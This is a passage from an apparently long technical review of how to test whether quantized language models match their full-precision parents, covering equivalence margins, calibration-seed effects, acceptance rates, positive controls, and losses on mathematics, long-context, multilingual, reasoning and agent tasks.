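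The table shows GPTQ's score minus AWQ's, in points, for each of the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

| Model | Benchmark | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Winner reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | −2.9 | −1.4 | +1.2 | −2.8 | −0.3 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | −11.1 | −9.8 | −8.0 | −8.8 | −10.7 | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | −0.9 | −9.1 | −2.3 | −1.5 | −1.7 | No |
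| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | +2.1 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +2.3 | +3.5 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | +0.7 | +0.9 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +1.2 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | +2.2 | +1.6 | −2.3 | +0.2 | +1.2 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | −1.6 | −2.7 | −4.7 | +1.8 | −1.4 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | +2.3 | −1.5 | −0.4 | −3.6 | −3.4 | Yes |

Which method was better depended on the calibration seed in five of the eight combinations. Singh had preregistered three as enough to support his hypothesis that the seed can reverse the ranking.

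The three GSM8K reversals are weak evidence, because with 1,000 questions each difference has a standard error of at least 1.3 points. The two MMLU reversals are much stronger evidence, with standard errors under 0.4 points and methods that differed in both cases by more than three standard errors in each direction.

Reversals would also be common between two equally good methods. If each seed were a coin toss between them, five seeds would produce at least one reversal 94% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that rankings of methods are meaningless. When Singh resampled the seeds and questions, the ranking by five-seed average changed in fewer than 5% of resamples for six of the eight combinations. However, a single file per method is too little evidence to rank the methods.

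Earlier studies of calibration data disagree. Singh cites Williams and Aletras, who found that the choice of calibration data substantially affects a quantized model's scores, and Paglieri and colleagues, who found that the effect is shrinking in newer models. Both groups varied the kind of text but did not measure whether the ranking of two methods stays the same when the sample changes.

For an equivalence claim, the spread among copies made by one method matters more than the ranking. GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B differed by up to 6.4 points on MMLU depending on the seed, so they can't all be within 2 points of the parent. A test result therefore applies only to the quantized file and serving setup tested. It doesn't establish how another file from the same method will perform, so a publisher who recalibrates has to test again.

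A claim about the quantization method requires a sample of copies. The exact binomial limit used for items in small test batteries also applies to these copies. If five copies made with different seeds all meet the margin, up to 45% of the method's copies could still miss it. Lowering that limit to 5% requires 59 copies that all meet the margin.

### Comparing output distributions

Benchmark scores record only whether an answer was right. A language model also gives a probability to every possible next token, so a tester can compare the quantized model's probabilities directly with its parent's. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) proposes the expected acceptance rate for this comparison. At each position in a text, the tester takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each possible next token and adds up these smaller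 values. The expected acceptance rate is the average of this sum over many positions.

Suppose the parent gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the copy gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The smaller probabilities for each token are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 0.9. Sampling with shared random numbers can make the two models choose the same token 90% of the time, which is the maximum possible. The remaining 0.1 is the total variation distance between the two distributions.

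The more common measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the parent's and the copy's probabilities. It has no upper limit and cannot be read directly as a rate of agreement, but its value in this example, 0.027, implies that the total variation distance is at most 0.116.

The acceptance rate can reveal changes that benchmark averages miss. Helcig and colleagues tested two 4-bit copies of Llama-3.3-70B that kept 99.5% and 99.9% of the parent's average benchmark score. The copies' acceptance rates were 0.96 and 0.95, so even if their sampling were matched to the parent's as closely as possible, they would choose a different token from the parent about once in every 22 to 26 tokens.

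The team's own method needed between 5.0 and 6.6 bits per weight, depending on the model, to reach a rate of about 0.99. It needed as few as 3.3 bits to keep 99% of the average score. Like a pooled test, this looser standard can miss a loss on a single benchmark. The team's 3.6-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B meets it but scores 2.5 points lower than its parent on MMLU-Pro.

Some of these differences affect users even when accuracy doesn't drop. On GSM8K, a 4.7-bit copy of Qwen3-8B generated 2.2% more reasoning tokens than its parent, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. A 5.7-bit copy with a higher acceptance rate showed no detectable increase.

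Helcig and colleagues also find that benchmark scores fall roughly in proportion to KL divergence when the divergence is small, and they use this relationship to predict scores without running the benchmarks. Singh cites a study by Nikolić and colleagues in which KL divergence no longer ranked copies reliably when they were close to their parents. A tester should therefore not rely on KL divergence alone to decide whether a copy meets a narrow margin.

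Disagreement does put a firm limit on net loss. The net loss is losses minus gains, so it can't exceed losses plus gains, which is the discordance. Two identical answers also get the same score from a consistent grader, so discordance can't exceed the share of items on which the answers differ:

net loss (in either direction) ≤ discordance ≤ share of answers that differ.

Singh's GPTQ and AWQ copies of Qwen2.5-7B gave different answers to 28.7% of the GSM8K questions. Exactly one copy was correct on 17.7%, and their accuracies differed by 0.6 points. The disagreement rate is a loose limit on the accuracy difference here, but it becomes useful when two models rarely disagree, and it requires no answer key. If parent and copy give identical answers to 149 independent questions, the exact binomial limit excludes a net accuracy change of more than 2 points in either direction.

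The acceptance rate gives a similar limit when the answer is a single token, such as a multiple-choice letter. The copy's probability of choosing the right letter can fall below the parent's by at most the total variation distance, which is one minus the acceptance rate. If the acceptance rate at the answer positions averages 0.99, the expected net loss in accuracy is at most 1 percentage point.

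Possible disagreements add up over longer answers. For a 200-token answer, a rate of 0.99 gives a limit of 200%, which rules nothing out. A 2-point limit would require a rate of 0.9999. The tester would also have to measure that rate on the parent's own answers to the battery, whereas Helcig and colleagues use separate calibration text.

These limits hold only when the models sample tokens according to their probabilities. In many benchmarks, the models always choose the most likely token. If the parent gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the copy gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the acceptance rate is 0.98, but the two models will choose different answers every time on such a benchmark.

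## Studies that set an equivalence margin in advance

Most of the verdicts so far come from applying a margin to results published for another purpose. A few researchers chose a margin before collecting their data, so they could not adjust it to suit the outcome. Singh registered a 2-point margin for his atlas and also pledged in advance that "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

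### Three verdicts for steered models

Bhandari and Wade (2026) set a margin of 3 percentage points in *Steering Under Compression*. They studied whether quantization increases the side effects of activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its intermediate values as it generates text. For example, steering a model toward more positive text can make it worse at mathematics.

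For each model, they found the steering strength that produced a set change in sentiment and measured how much GSM8K accuracy the model lost at that strength. They then subtracted the 16-bit parent's loss from the quantized copy's loss, so a positive result means that steering reduced the copy's accuracy more than the parent's. Each accuracy measurement used about 200 questions, and they repeated the procedure five times for each model and precision with fresh samples of questions and prompts.

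They call a result equivalent if its 90% interval lies between −3 and +3 points, meaningfully worse if the whole interval lies above +3, and inconclusive otherwise. The table shows the extra loss from steering in percentage points, with 90% intervals.

| Model | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1 (−3.9 to 1.6) | 1.4 (−1.6 to 4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2 (−3.9 to 6.3) | 1.2 (−5.5 to 7.9) |
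| Mistral-7B | −2.4 (−7.0 to 2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) |
| All three pooled | −1.0 (−2.6 to 0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to 3.3) |

All six single-model results are inconclusive. Three of them (Qwen and Mistral at INT8, and Mistral at NF4) would pass a non-inferiority test at the same margin, because their upper limits are below 3 points.

Steering reduced accuracy less in Mistral's NF4 copy than in its parent, but NF4 had already cut the unsteered GSM8K score from 54.5% to 36.5%, which left less accuracy for steering to remove. A copy can therefore be equivalent in this study and still be much worse at mathematics than its parent. Bhandari and Wade write that unsteered scores varied by less than four points in the other models they tested, but by their own figures Gemma-2-9B fell from 81.7% to 76.7% under NF4.

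They also changed their scoring software after a first look at the results, because it had failed to read some correct answers. The change moved 1,644 answers from being scored wrong to being scored right. They applied it to every model and precision, checked the affected answers, and kept the margin and the three verdicts as planned.

### What an average over models supports

Before the main experiment, Bhandari and Wade calculated that a single model had almost no chance of passing the equivalence test at realistic sample sizes. They planned to pool 12 results, from four models and three behaviours. They report sentiment for only three models, so they present the pooled INT8 result of "equivalent" as descriptive and not as the planned confirmation.

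An average can hide large differences between models, so under the plan a pooled estimate counted as confirmatory only if it met two limits on heterogeneity, both across models and across behaviours. I², the share of the variation between results that exceeds what sampling error would produce, had to be below 50%. τ (tau), the estimated standard deviation of the true effects, had to be no more than 5.8 points.

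For INT8, the estimates of I² and of τ across models were both zero. For NF4, τ was 4.7 points, which is within the limit, but I² was 81%, so the pool failed the rule. The NF4 average of −1.7 describes none of the three models well, since two had small positive estimates and Mistral's was −8.0.

The limit on τ is lenient for a 3-point margin. If the true effects averaged zero with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, about 60% of models would fall outside the margin. Three models also give very little information about τ. The Q-profile method, a standard calculation, gives a one-sided 95% upper limit on τ of nearly 8 points from the published INT8 intervals, so the estimate of zero for τ doesn't show that the models respond alike.

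The INT8 conclusion also depends on how the pooled interval accounts for the small number of models, which is three. The normal multiplier of 1.645 reproduces the published interval. Within each model, Bhandari and Wade use a larger multiplier from the t distribution, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Applying the same correction to three models raises the multiplier to 2.92 and widens the interval to −3.9 to 2.0 points. The pooled result would then be inconclusive, though it would still exclude an average extra loss above 2 points.

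Even a sound pooled result describes only the average over a group of models. It can support a claim that a quantization method usually does little harm, but a developer who releases one quantized model needs an interval for that model.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests q4_K_M, a 4-bit llama.cpp format, separately for each model size on 542 coding tasks. The margin is 3 points, or about 16 tasks. After correction for testing four sizes, a paired score test of non-inferiority gives p-values of 0.051 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, below 0.001 for the 3-billion one and 0.051 for the 7-billion one. The exact bootstrap used to compute the intervals gives 0.041, below 0.001 and 0.041 for the same three models.

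The 3-billion-parameter copy passes both tests, which rules out a loss of 3 points or more. The other two copies pass one test and fail the other, so anyone who could choose the test after seeing the results could decide whether they pass. A plan therefore has to set both the test and the margin in advance.

### Equivalence in judged quality

Many tasks, such as explaining why the seasons change, have no single right answer to score against. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) had another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, rate each response from 1 to 7, given only the prompt and the response. Before the run, Kaplan set a margin of 0.3 rating points as the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

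The battery had 220 prompts: 40 for English prose, 40 for Chinese prose, 60 for short Python functions, 40 with arithmetic word problems, and 40 with harder problems in mathematics and programming. Each 16-bit parent answered every prompt twice. Kaplan averaged the parent's two ratings to reduce noise, then compared each copy's rating with that average.

The table shows the losses in rating points, where a positive number means the copy is worse. The 90% intervals were calculated for this report from the published standard deviations.

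| Parent | Copy | Mean loss | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | NF4, 4-bit | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.08 | Equivalent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HQQ, 3-bit | 0.70 | 0.57 to 0.83 | Worse |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NF4, 4-bit | 0.10 | −0.02 to 0.22 | Equivalent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HQQ, 3-bit | 1.84 | 1.64 to 2.04 | Worse |

The NF4 results rule out average losses above 0.08 points for Qwen and 0.22 for Llama. Kaplan's control for Llama was a faster way of generating text that in theory leaves the output distribution unchanged, yet it showed a loss of 0.14 points. NF4's measured loss of 0.10 points for Llama is therefore no larger than the control's.

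A margin of 0.3 on a seven-point scale allows a substantial loss of accuracy. On the harder problems, Qwen's correct answers were rated 6.07 on average and its wrong answers 2.45. If ratings fell only because right answers became wrong, an average drop of 0.3 would mean about 8% of the answers had changed from right to wrong.

Kaplan also concludes that NF4 is indistinguishable from full precision within a margin of 0.3 points in every domain, but his data don't support this. His tables show equivalence in three of the five domains for Qwen and only in arithmetic for Llama. The other results are undetermined. On the harder problems, for example, the 95% interval for Llama extends to a loss of 0.46 points, which exceeds the margin.

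Forty prompts are too few for these separate verdicts. Replacing the discordance rate in the planning formula with the variance of the rating differences gives n = 8.56 × variance / m². Kaplan would need about 120 prompts for Qwen and 190 for Llama to have an 80% chance of passing an undamaged copy on the harder problems.

### Showing that the test can detect a loss

Kaplan's positive controls were two deliberately damaged versions of Qwen. Both ran only the first 15 of the model's 28 layers for each token and estimated the cached values that the other layers would have produced. One version also replaced recent estimates with exact values every 16 tokens, which limited the damage.

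Kaplan recorded predicted losses of 0.59 points with recalculation and 1.05 without it, based on earlier measurements. The measured losses in the new run were 1.07 and 1.67 points. The test detected both losses and put them in the right order, but the predictions were 55% and 63% of the measured values. Kaplan attributes the gap to the earlier run, which always chose the most likely token and did not include the harder problems. His results by domain suggest that the harder problems account for most of the gap, because without them the losses would have been 0.74 and 1.30 points.

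These controls show that the judge detects serious damage, but both losses are more than three times the margin. Kaplan could have made a subtler control by taking 62 of the 220 responses, chosen at random, from the version with recalculation and the rest from the undamaged parent. The expected loss would then be about 0.3 points, and repeating the random choice would show how often the test detects a loss of that size.

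Positive controls matter especially for equivalence tests because a faulty test tends to make two models look alike. If a configuration error loads the 16-bit parent in both runs, the net loss will be close to zero, the interval will be narrow, and the supposed copy will pass. Adding items will narrow the interval further without revealing the mistake, because a confidence interval accounts for the random choice of items but not for a test that can't detect damage. A positive control, such as a badly damaged 2-bit copy run through the same software, would expose the error if its score also matched the parent's.

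Bhandari and Wade planned to use MMLU to measure how much steering harmed the model's capabilities. Before their main analysis, they found that MMLU scores stayed flat however strongly they steered. As a positive control, they applied the steering at every position in the text instead of only the last, and accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. MMLU could therefore detect damage, but not with the planned setup, because the model answers a multiple-choice question in one forward pass and steering the last position affected it only once. They switched to GSM8K, where the model writes out its reasoning and the steering acts on every token. If they had kept MMLU, they could have found equivalence at every precision just because the steering barely affected the answers.

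A preregistered experiment from August 2026 tested whether quantization changes signs of distress in small language models. The researcher first planned to use quantized copies of a second model, SmolLM3-3B, as a positive control, but nobody knew how much quantization should change that model's behaviour, so the copies could not validate the test. The researcher instead wrote 45 transcripts with known levels of distress and gave them to the judge model. The judge ranked the levels of frustration perfectly, but it gave every transcript the maximum score for stability of tone, even when the tone collapsed completely, so its scores could not have shown whether quantization affects tone.

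The same experiment had a screen to exclude copies too damaged to give meaningful answers. It rejected every version of SmolLM3, including the unquantized parent. One set of conversations repeated the same rejection of the model's answer at each turn, and the model reasonably gave that answer again. The screen counted these repetitions as a sign that the model was stuck in a loop. The researcher changed the rule to require the same answer to at least three different prompts, and the screen then flagged fewer than 2% of SmolLM3's samples. The parent's failure exposed the bug, which would have looked like damage from quantization if it had affected only the copies. Testers should therefore run the parent through every screen first.

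A finding of equivalence is more convincing when the same procedure also finds large differences in other comparisons. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, an ICML 2026 paper that does not concern quantization, tests whether measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, changes when an evaluator sees only the model's most likely tokens. The paper sets a margin of 0.02 in advance and finds equivalence, with differences no larger than 0.00006. It also gives a mathematical argument that limits the possible effect. The same procedure finds differences of 0.15 to 0.29 when the method of combining confidence scores changes, so it can detect effects well above the margin.

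### The minimum detectable effect

Some researchers fix a minimum detectable effect in advance instead of an equivalence margin. This is the smallest true loss that a significance test has a chosen chance, usually 80%, of detecting. For a two-sided test at the 5% level it is approximately

(1.960 + 0.842) × √(p/n),

where p is the discordance rate and n the number of items. The distress experiment, for example, used 154 scenarios to measure how often a model tried to end a conversation, and could reliably detect a change of 12.7 percentage points. The rate changed by about 1 point or less in the 8-bit and 4-bit copies. The researcher set no equivalence margin, so this result is not a finding of equivalence.

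Zhuang and colleagues recommend stating the minimum detectable effect before a quantization test. Their pilot compared four models with their NF4 copies on four benchmarks, using 500 items for each of the 16 comparisons. The minimum detectable effect was 4.0 points assuming 10% discordance, and would be 2.8 points at 5%. The observed differences ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 1.0.

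An observed difference below the minimum detectable effect doesn't rule out a true loss as large as that effect. If a copy's true loss were exactly 4.0 points, about half of all samples would show a smaller loss. A difference below the minimum detectable effect can still be statistically significant. With 500 items and 10% discordance, any difference above about 2.8 points is significant. The largest loss, 3.2 points for OPT-2.7B on the pronoun-resolution test WinoGrande, would then have a p-value of about 0.02. This is weak evidence of damage, because chance would produce at least one p-value that low in about a third of sets of 16 independent comparisons.

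The losses that the pilot excludes depend on the discordance rate, which is unknown. The table shows the upper ends of the 90% intervals, in percentage points, under three assumptions. The middle column covers the eight comparisons for Llama-2 and Mistral, the two 7-billion-parameter models. All eight showed losses of 0.4 to 0.8 points.

| Assumption | 7-billion-parameter models | OPT-2.7B on WinoGrande |
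|---|---|---|
| Treat the scores as unpaired | 5.1 to 6.0 | 8.3 |
| 10% discordance | 2.7 to 3.1 | 5.5 |
| 5% discordance | 2.0 to 2.4 | 4.8 |

With 10% discordance, the interval extends 2.3 points on either side of the estimate, so no comparison could have shown equivalence within 2 points.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which examines changes in the models used as judges, reports the smallest margin that the data would have met for each null result. It calls this margin an exclusion bound because nobody chose it in advance. The paper treats one result, from 33 observations and with a bound of 0.427 standard deviations, as inconclusive.

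Pooling the eight comparisons for the larger models gives an average loss of 0.6 points and a tighter bound. At 10% discordance, the upper limit on the average loss is at most 1.8 points, even if both models changed their answers on the same questions. That limit stays below 2 points at discordance rates up to about 14%. The bound applies to the average across two models and four benchmarks, so either model could still have lost more than 2 points on any one benchmark.

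## Where losses appear by type of task

An average loss of 0.6 points may mean a small loss on every task, or a serious loss on a few tasks and none on the rest. At 4 bits and below, the loss is often concentrated in a few types of task. Scores usually drop least on short multiple-choice questions and can drop far more on worked mathematics, long inputs and long sequences of actions. Few studies that compare task types publish item-level results, so most of the 90% intervals below treat the parent's and the quantized model's scores as unpaired, which usually makes the intervals wider than paired ones.

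### Knowledge, mathematics, code and instructions

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared compression methods on several kinds of task. Its main models date from 2024, so the results are not a guide to current releases. The table shows how many percentage points Llama-3.1-8B lost with 4-bit weights.

| Benchmark | Questions | Parent's score | Loss with AWQ | Loss with GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
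| MMLU | 14,042 | 61.4 | 0.2 (−0.8 to 1.1) | 0.0 (−0.9 to 1.0) |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 76.8 | 3.5 (0.7 to 6.3) | 5.2 (2.4 to 8.0) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 30.2 | 8.2 (3.7 to 12.7) | 10.4 (5.9 to 14.9) |

GPTQ left the MMLU score intact but cut the MATH-500 score by a third. Qwen-2.5-7B lost only 0.1 points on GSM8K and at most 3.4 on MATH-500 with the same two methods, so the gap between losses on knowledge and mathematics tasks varies by model.

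The newer NVFP4 format shows a similar but less certain gap. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.8 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MMLU, with 200 items per task and five seeds. If every seed used the same 200 items and 10% of them were discordant, the paired intervals would be about 0.1 to 7.5 points for GSM8K and −2.4 to 5.0 for MMLU. These intervals overlap too much to establish which task lost more. The result still supports the paper's rule that a small loss on a knowledge benchmark is not enough to approve a 4-bit model for mathematics or code.

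Smaller models lose more. *Capability-Specific Degradation of Quantized Small Language Models* (Rahimov, 2026) tested seven models of 1 to 4 billion parameters in NF4. SmolLM2-1.7B lost 8.9 points on GSM8K (5.7 to 12.0) but only 1.7 on HellaSwag (0.7 to 2.8). Rahimov's main table gives relative losses, which can mislead when the parent's score is low. On MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, SmolLM2 fell from 3.9% to 3.2%, a relative loss of about a sixth but only 0.7 points.

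In the same study, the relative change on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, ranged from a 6% gain to a 23% loss across six models. The seventh, SmolLM2, lost 57%, but Rahimov tested it with a different prompt format. Each problem is worth only 0.6 percentage points, so chance could explain much of the variation.

A harder task can lose fewer points than an easier one but a larger share of the parent's score. *Exploring the Trade-Offs* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that a 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.3 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on the hardest level of MATH. The parent scored 76.7% on GSM8K and 11.7% on the hardest level of MATH, so the copy lost 4% of the parent's score on GSM8K and 14% on MATH.

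A quantized model can get worse at following instructions without getting worse at other tasks. Lee and colleagues' AWQ copy of the 405-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 matched its parent on GSM8K and gained 1.7 points on MMLU, but it fell from 76.2% to 47.5% on IFEval, which has 541 prompts. A 4-bit GPTQ copy lost only 3.3 points on IFEval, so a faulty file or a serving bug may be a better explanation for the drop than the bit width. *QUASAR* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B in NVFP4 fell from 84.8% to 80.6% on IFEval even after quantization-aware training, a loss of 4.2 points (about 0.4 to 8.0). The paper's own training method reduced the loss to 3.6 points.

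### Long inputs and other languages

*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of long inputs, but the models it tested are now dated. It used 9,700 test examples and five models from the Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 families. In most examples, the model has to find a fact hidden in a long text. Averaged over all tasks, the two 8-bit methods lost 0.2 and 0.8 points, though the paper is inconsistent about which loss belongs to which method. At 4 bits, AWQ lost 1.8 points, GPTQ 2.7 and NF4 6.9.

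The worst case was an NF4 copy of Llama-3.1-70B, which lost 59 points on OneRuler, a retrieval test in 26 languages. That score covers 5,200 examples of 64,000 or 128,000 tokens. If the examples are independent, the 90% interval extends at most 1.8 points on either side. The same format did little harm to Qwen-2.5-72B, so you can't predict the loss from the bit width and format without also knowing the model.

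Retrieval losses grew with input length. At 128,000 tokens, models quantized with the worst 4-bit method lost an average of 23 points. Losses were smaller on NoCha, which asks about whole novels, but the 16-bit parents scored only about 30% there, close to the 25% expected from guessing. NoCha therefore couldn't show whether quantization harms reasoning over books.

In these studies, quantized models lost more on multilingual tests than on English ones. On OneRuler, the 4-bit methods lost between 2.1 and 4.6 points in English, while NF4 lost 14 points in other widely used languages and 8.4 in low-resource ones. In von Rad and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B lost nothing on English MMLU but 6.7 points on a version covering 14 languages. In Rahimov's tests, five small models lost 12% to 23% of their multilingual mathematics scores, while their English GSM8K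 results ranged from a 3% gain to an 11% loss.

Eight-bit copies do much better. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares an FP8 copy with its 16-bit parent on 32 benchmarks, many in Indian languages. The copy scored 0.06 points higher on average, with higher scores on 17 benchmarks and lower scores on 15. Translation and code scores fell slightly. The average leaves out IFBench, an instruction-following test on which the FP8 copy returned an empty answer 11.7% of the time and the parent 10.3%. A retention test should count empty answers because they are failures for the user.

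*Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin, 2026) reports relative losses of up to 57% for an 8-bit copy of gpt-oss-20b. The tested file is called gpt-oss-20b-ShiningValiant3, which suggests that someone trained the model further before quantizing it. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of quantization. The 8-bit Qwen-2.5-7B stayed within 0.6 points of its parent on all five Bangla tests. Llama-3.1-8B lost 2.5 points on Bangla MMLU, although the paper's text puts every Llama loss below one point.

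There is little evidence on long inputs for current models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that NVFP4 lowered scores by an average of 0.6 points for its 375-billion-parameter model and 1.1 points for its 32-billion-parameter model, but warns that these short-context benchmarks don't establish accuracy at the full context length. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that NVFP4 recovers 98.98% of the median benchmark score. A median can stay high even if scores on a few benchmarks fall sharply, so it can't rule out a loss confined to long inputs.

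### Long reasoning

Reasoning models may write tens of thousands of tokens before answering. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) finds that 8-bit and 4-bit weights largely preserve accuracy and reasoning length. At 3 bits, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 17.5% to 4.5%, and its average reasoning length rose from 19,100 to 38,800 tokens. A 14-billion-parameter model lost only 4.0 points on average with the same 3-bit method.

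At 2 bits, models often fail to finish their answers. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that loops and exhausted token budgets increase slightly in Qwen3-32B and much more in Qwen3-8B. In a test on 40 MATH-500 problems in *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 26 and the "2-bit" copy solved 20, a loss of 15 points (−3 to 33). The number of answers that hit the length limit rose from 10 to 16. The "2-bit" label is misleading, because the copy takes 7.23 bits per weight when its lookup tables are counted. In the paper's larger test of 262 problems, a penalty on repeated text narrowed the gap to the 16-bit parent, so some of the apparent loss of ability came from answers that didn't stop.

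The choice of 4-bit format matters less than early results suggested. *M2XFP* (2026) reports that MXFP4 reduced accuracy by 12% on reasoning tasks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from the older DeepSeek-R1. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reduced the average gap between MXFP4 and NVFP4 from 10% to under 1% by choosing the scales better. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) compared the best copy in each format for six small models, and MXFP4 did better for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B while NVFP4 did better for the other four. The other quantization settings could matter as much as the format.

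### Multi-step tool use

Prejzner's 67 Polish tasks each require up to six tool calls. The study doesn't include a 16-bit parent, so it measures only the loss from one quantized copy to another. The table shows the published paired differences in percentage points.

| Model | Change in precision | Loss | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 7B | 4-bit to 3-bit | 4.5 | −4.5 to 14.9 | 19.4 |
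| Bielik 7B | 3-bit to 2-bit | 31.3 | 20.9 to 43.3 | 22.4 |
| Bielik 11B | 4-bit to 3-bit | −17.9 | −32.8 to −3.0 | 29.8 |
| Bielik 11B | 3-bit to 2-bit | 67.2 | 55.2 to 79.1 | 23.9 |
| PLLuM 8B | 3-bit to 2-bit | 20.9 | 11.9 to 31.3 | 19.4 |

These intervals, 19 to 30 points wide, are narrow enough to establish a collapse at 2 bits in all three models but too wide to show equivalence within any useful margin. In a paired comparison of the 8-bit and 4-bit copies, the 7B model lost 4 tasks and gained 8 at 4 bits, a net gain of 6 points (90% interval from a 3-point loss to a 14-point gain). The 11B model lost 19 and gained 1, a net loss of 27 points (17 to 36). Its 3-bit copy did much better than its 4-bit copy, so rounding error alone is unlikely to explain the loss, and Prejzner offers no other explanation.

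Current models in NVFP4 show small differences on longer agent tasks. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) report these scores:

| Model | Benchmark | Tasks | 16-bit | NVFP4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 56.4 | 53.9 | 2.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 70.7 | 69.5 | 1.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5, stronger model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 60.7 | 62.8 | −2.1 |
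| Nemotron 3.5, stronger model | SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5, weaker model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 24.4 | 22.1 | 2.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5, weaker model | SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 0.0 |

Neither report gives intervals for these comparisons. If one model passed and the other failed on 20% of tasks in a single attempt, the 90% interval would be ±7.8 points for Terminal-Bench and ±3.3 for SWE-bench. Averaging several attempts would narrow both intervals, but the Terminal-Bench differences would probably still be too small to distinguish from noise. In the Ultra comparison, the vLLM version changed along with the precision.

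Agents can recover from mistakes, so a final score may hide an increase in errors. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested Gemma-4 and Qwen agents on τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer. Each comparison covered 114 tasks, attempted four times each. With 4-bit AWQ weights, Gemma-4-31B's score on telecom tasks fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%, and the two scores were equivalent within a wide margin of 7.5 points. However, the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%.

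The benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends an episode. When Jang and colleagues counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the gap between parent and copy grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. They calculated this from existing logs rather than rerunning the agents under the stricter limit, which might have changed how episodes unfolded. The larger gap still matters for agents that take actions they can't retry or undo. Most of their other models, including all the Qwen-3.6 agents, showed no significant rise in errors.

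The choice of which tasks to count can reverse a comparison. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) tested how 8-bit and 4-bit copies recover when a tool temporarily fails, using 20 tasks and five prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B under one prompt, the 4-bit copy was 17.5 points ahead when each copy was scored only on the tasks it could complete without faults. This method can favor a copy that fails the hard tasks outright, because its recovery is then measured on easier tasks. Scoring both copies on the same tasks showed no difference, and scoring the whole process put the 8-bit copy 28.3 points ahead.

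Dropping unfinished runs carries a similar risk. Two of the four agent comparisons in *Jet-QSparse* (2026) include only the SWE-bench problems that both versions completed, which were 468 of the 500 in one comparison and 477 in the other. If quantization makes an agent run out of time more often, this rule excludes those failures, which the test is meant to detect. *Jet-QSparse* calls these comparisons exploratory and does not claim equivalence.

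### Why losses are uneven

Long tasks give small errors more chances to matter. Suppose a task has 30 steps, any failed step ruins it, and the parent never fails. If quantization adds a 0.5% chance of failure at each step, the copy completes the task with probability

0.995^30 = 0.860,

so it loses 14.0 points. On a one-step question, the same copy loses half a point. A copy that lost 2 points per step, right at the limit of a 2-point margin, would lose 45 points over 30 steps.

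The loss in points is smaller if the parent also fails at some steps. A parent with a 2% chance of failure per step completes 54.5% of the tasks, and a copy with a 2.5% chance completes 46.8%, a loss of 7.8 points. The loss is also smaller if the agent can recover from failures. If the agent in the original example repaired half of the added failures, it would lose 7.2 points instead of 14.0.

*ReSET* (2026) gives accumulated error as a reason why 4-bit formats are difficult for reasoning models. This could mean that a constant error rate produces more errors over a longer task, as in the example, or that each error makes the next more likely. Jang and colleagues found evidence against errors becoming more likely as the context grows. The 4-bit Gemma agent made wrong-tool calls 1.3 to 2.0 times as often as its parent at every stage of a conversation, with no rise towards the end. Accumulation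 can't explain 37 of the 64 failures in Prejzner's 2-bit 11B model, because they came at the first step, when the model gave a final answer without calling a tool.

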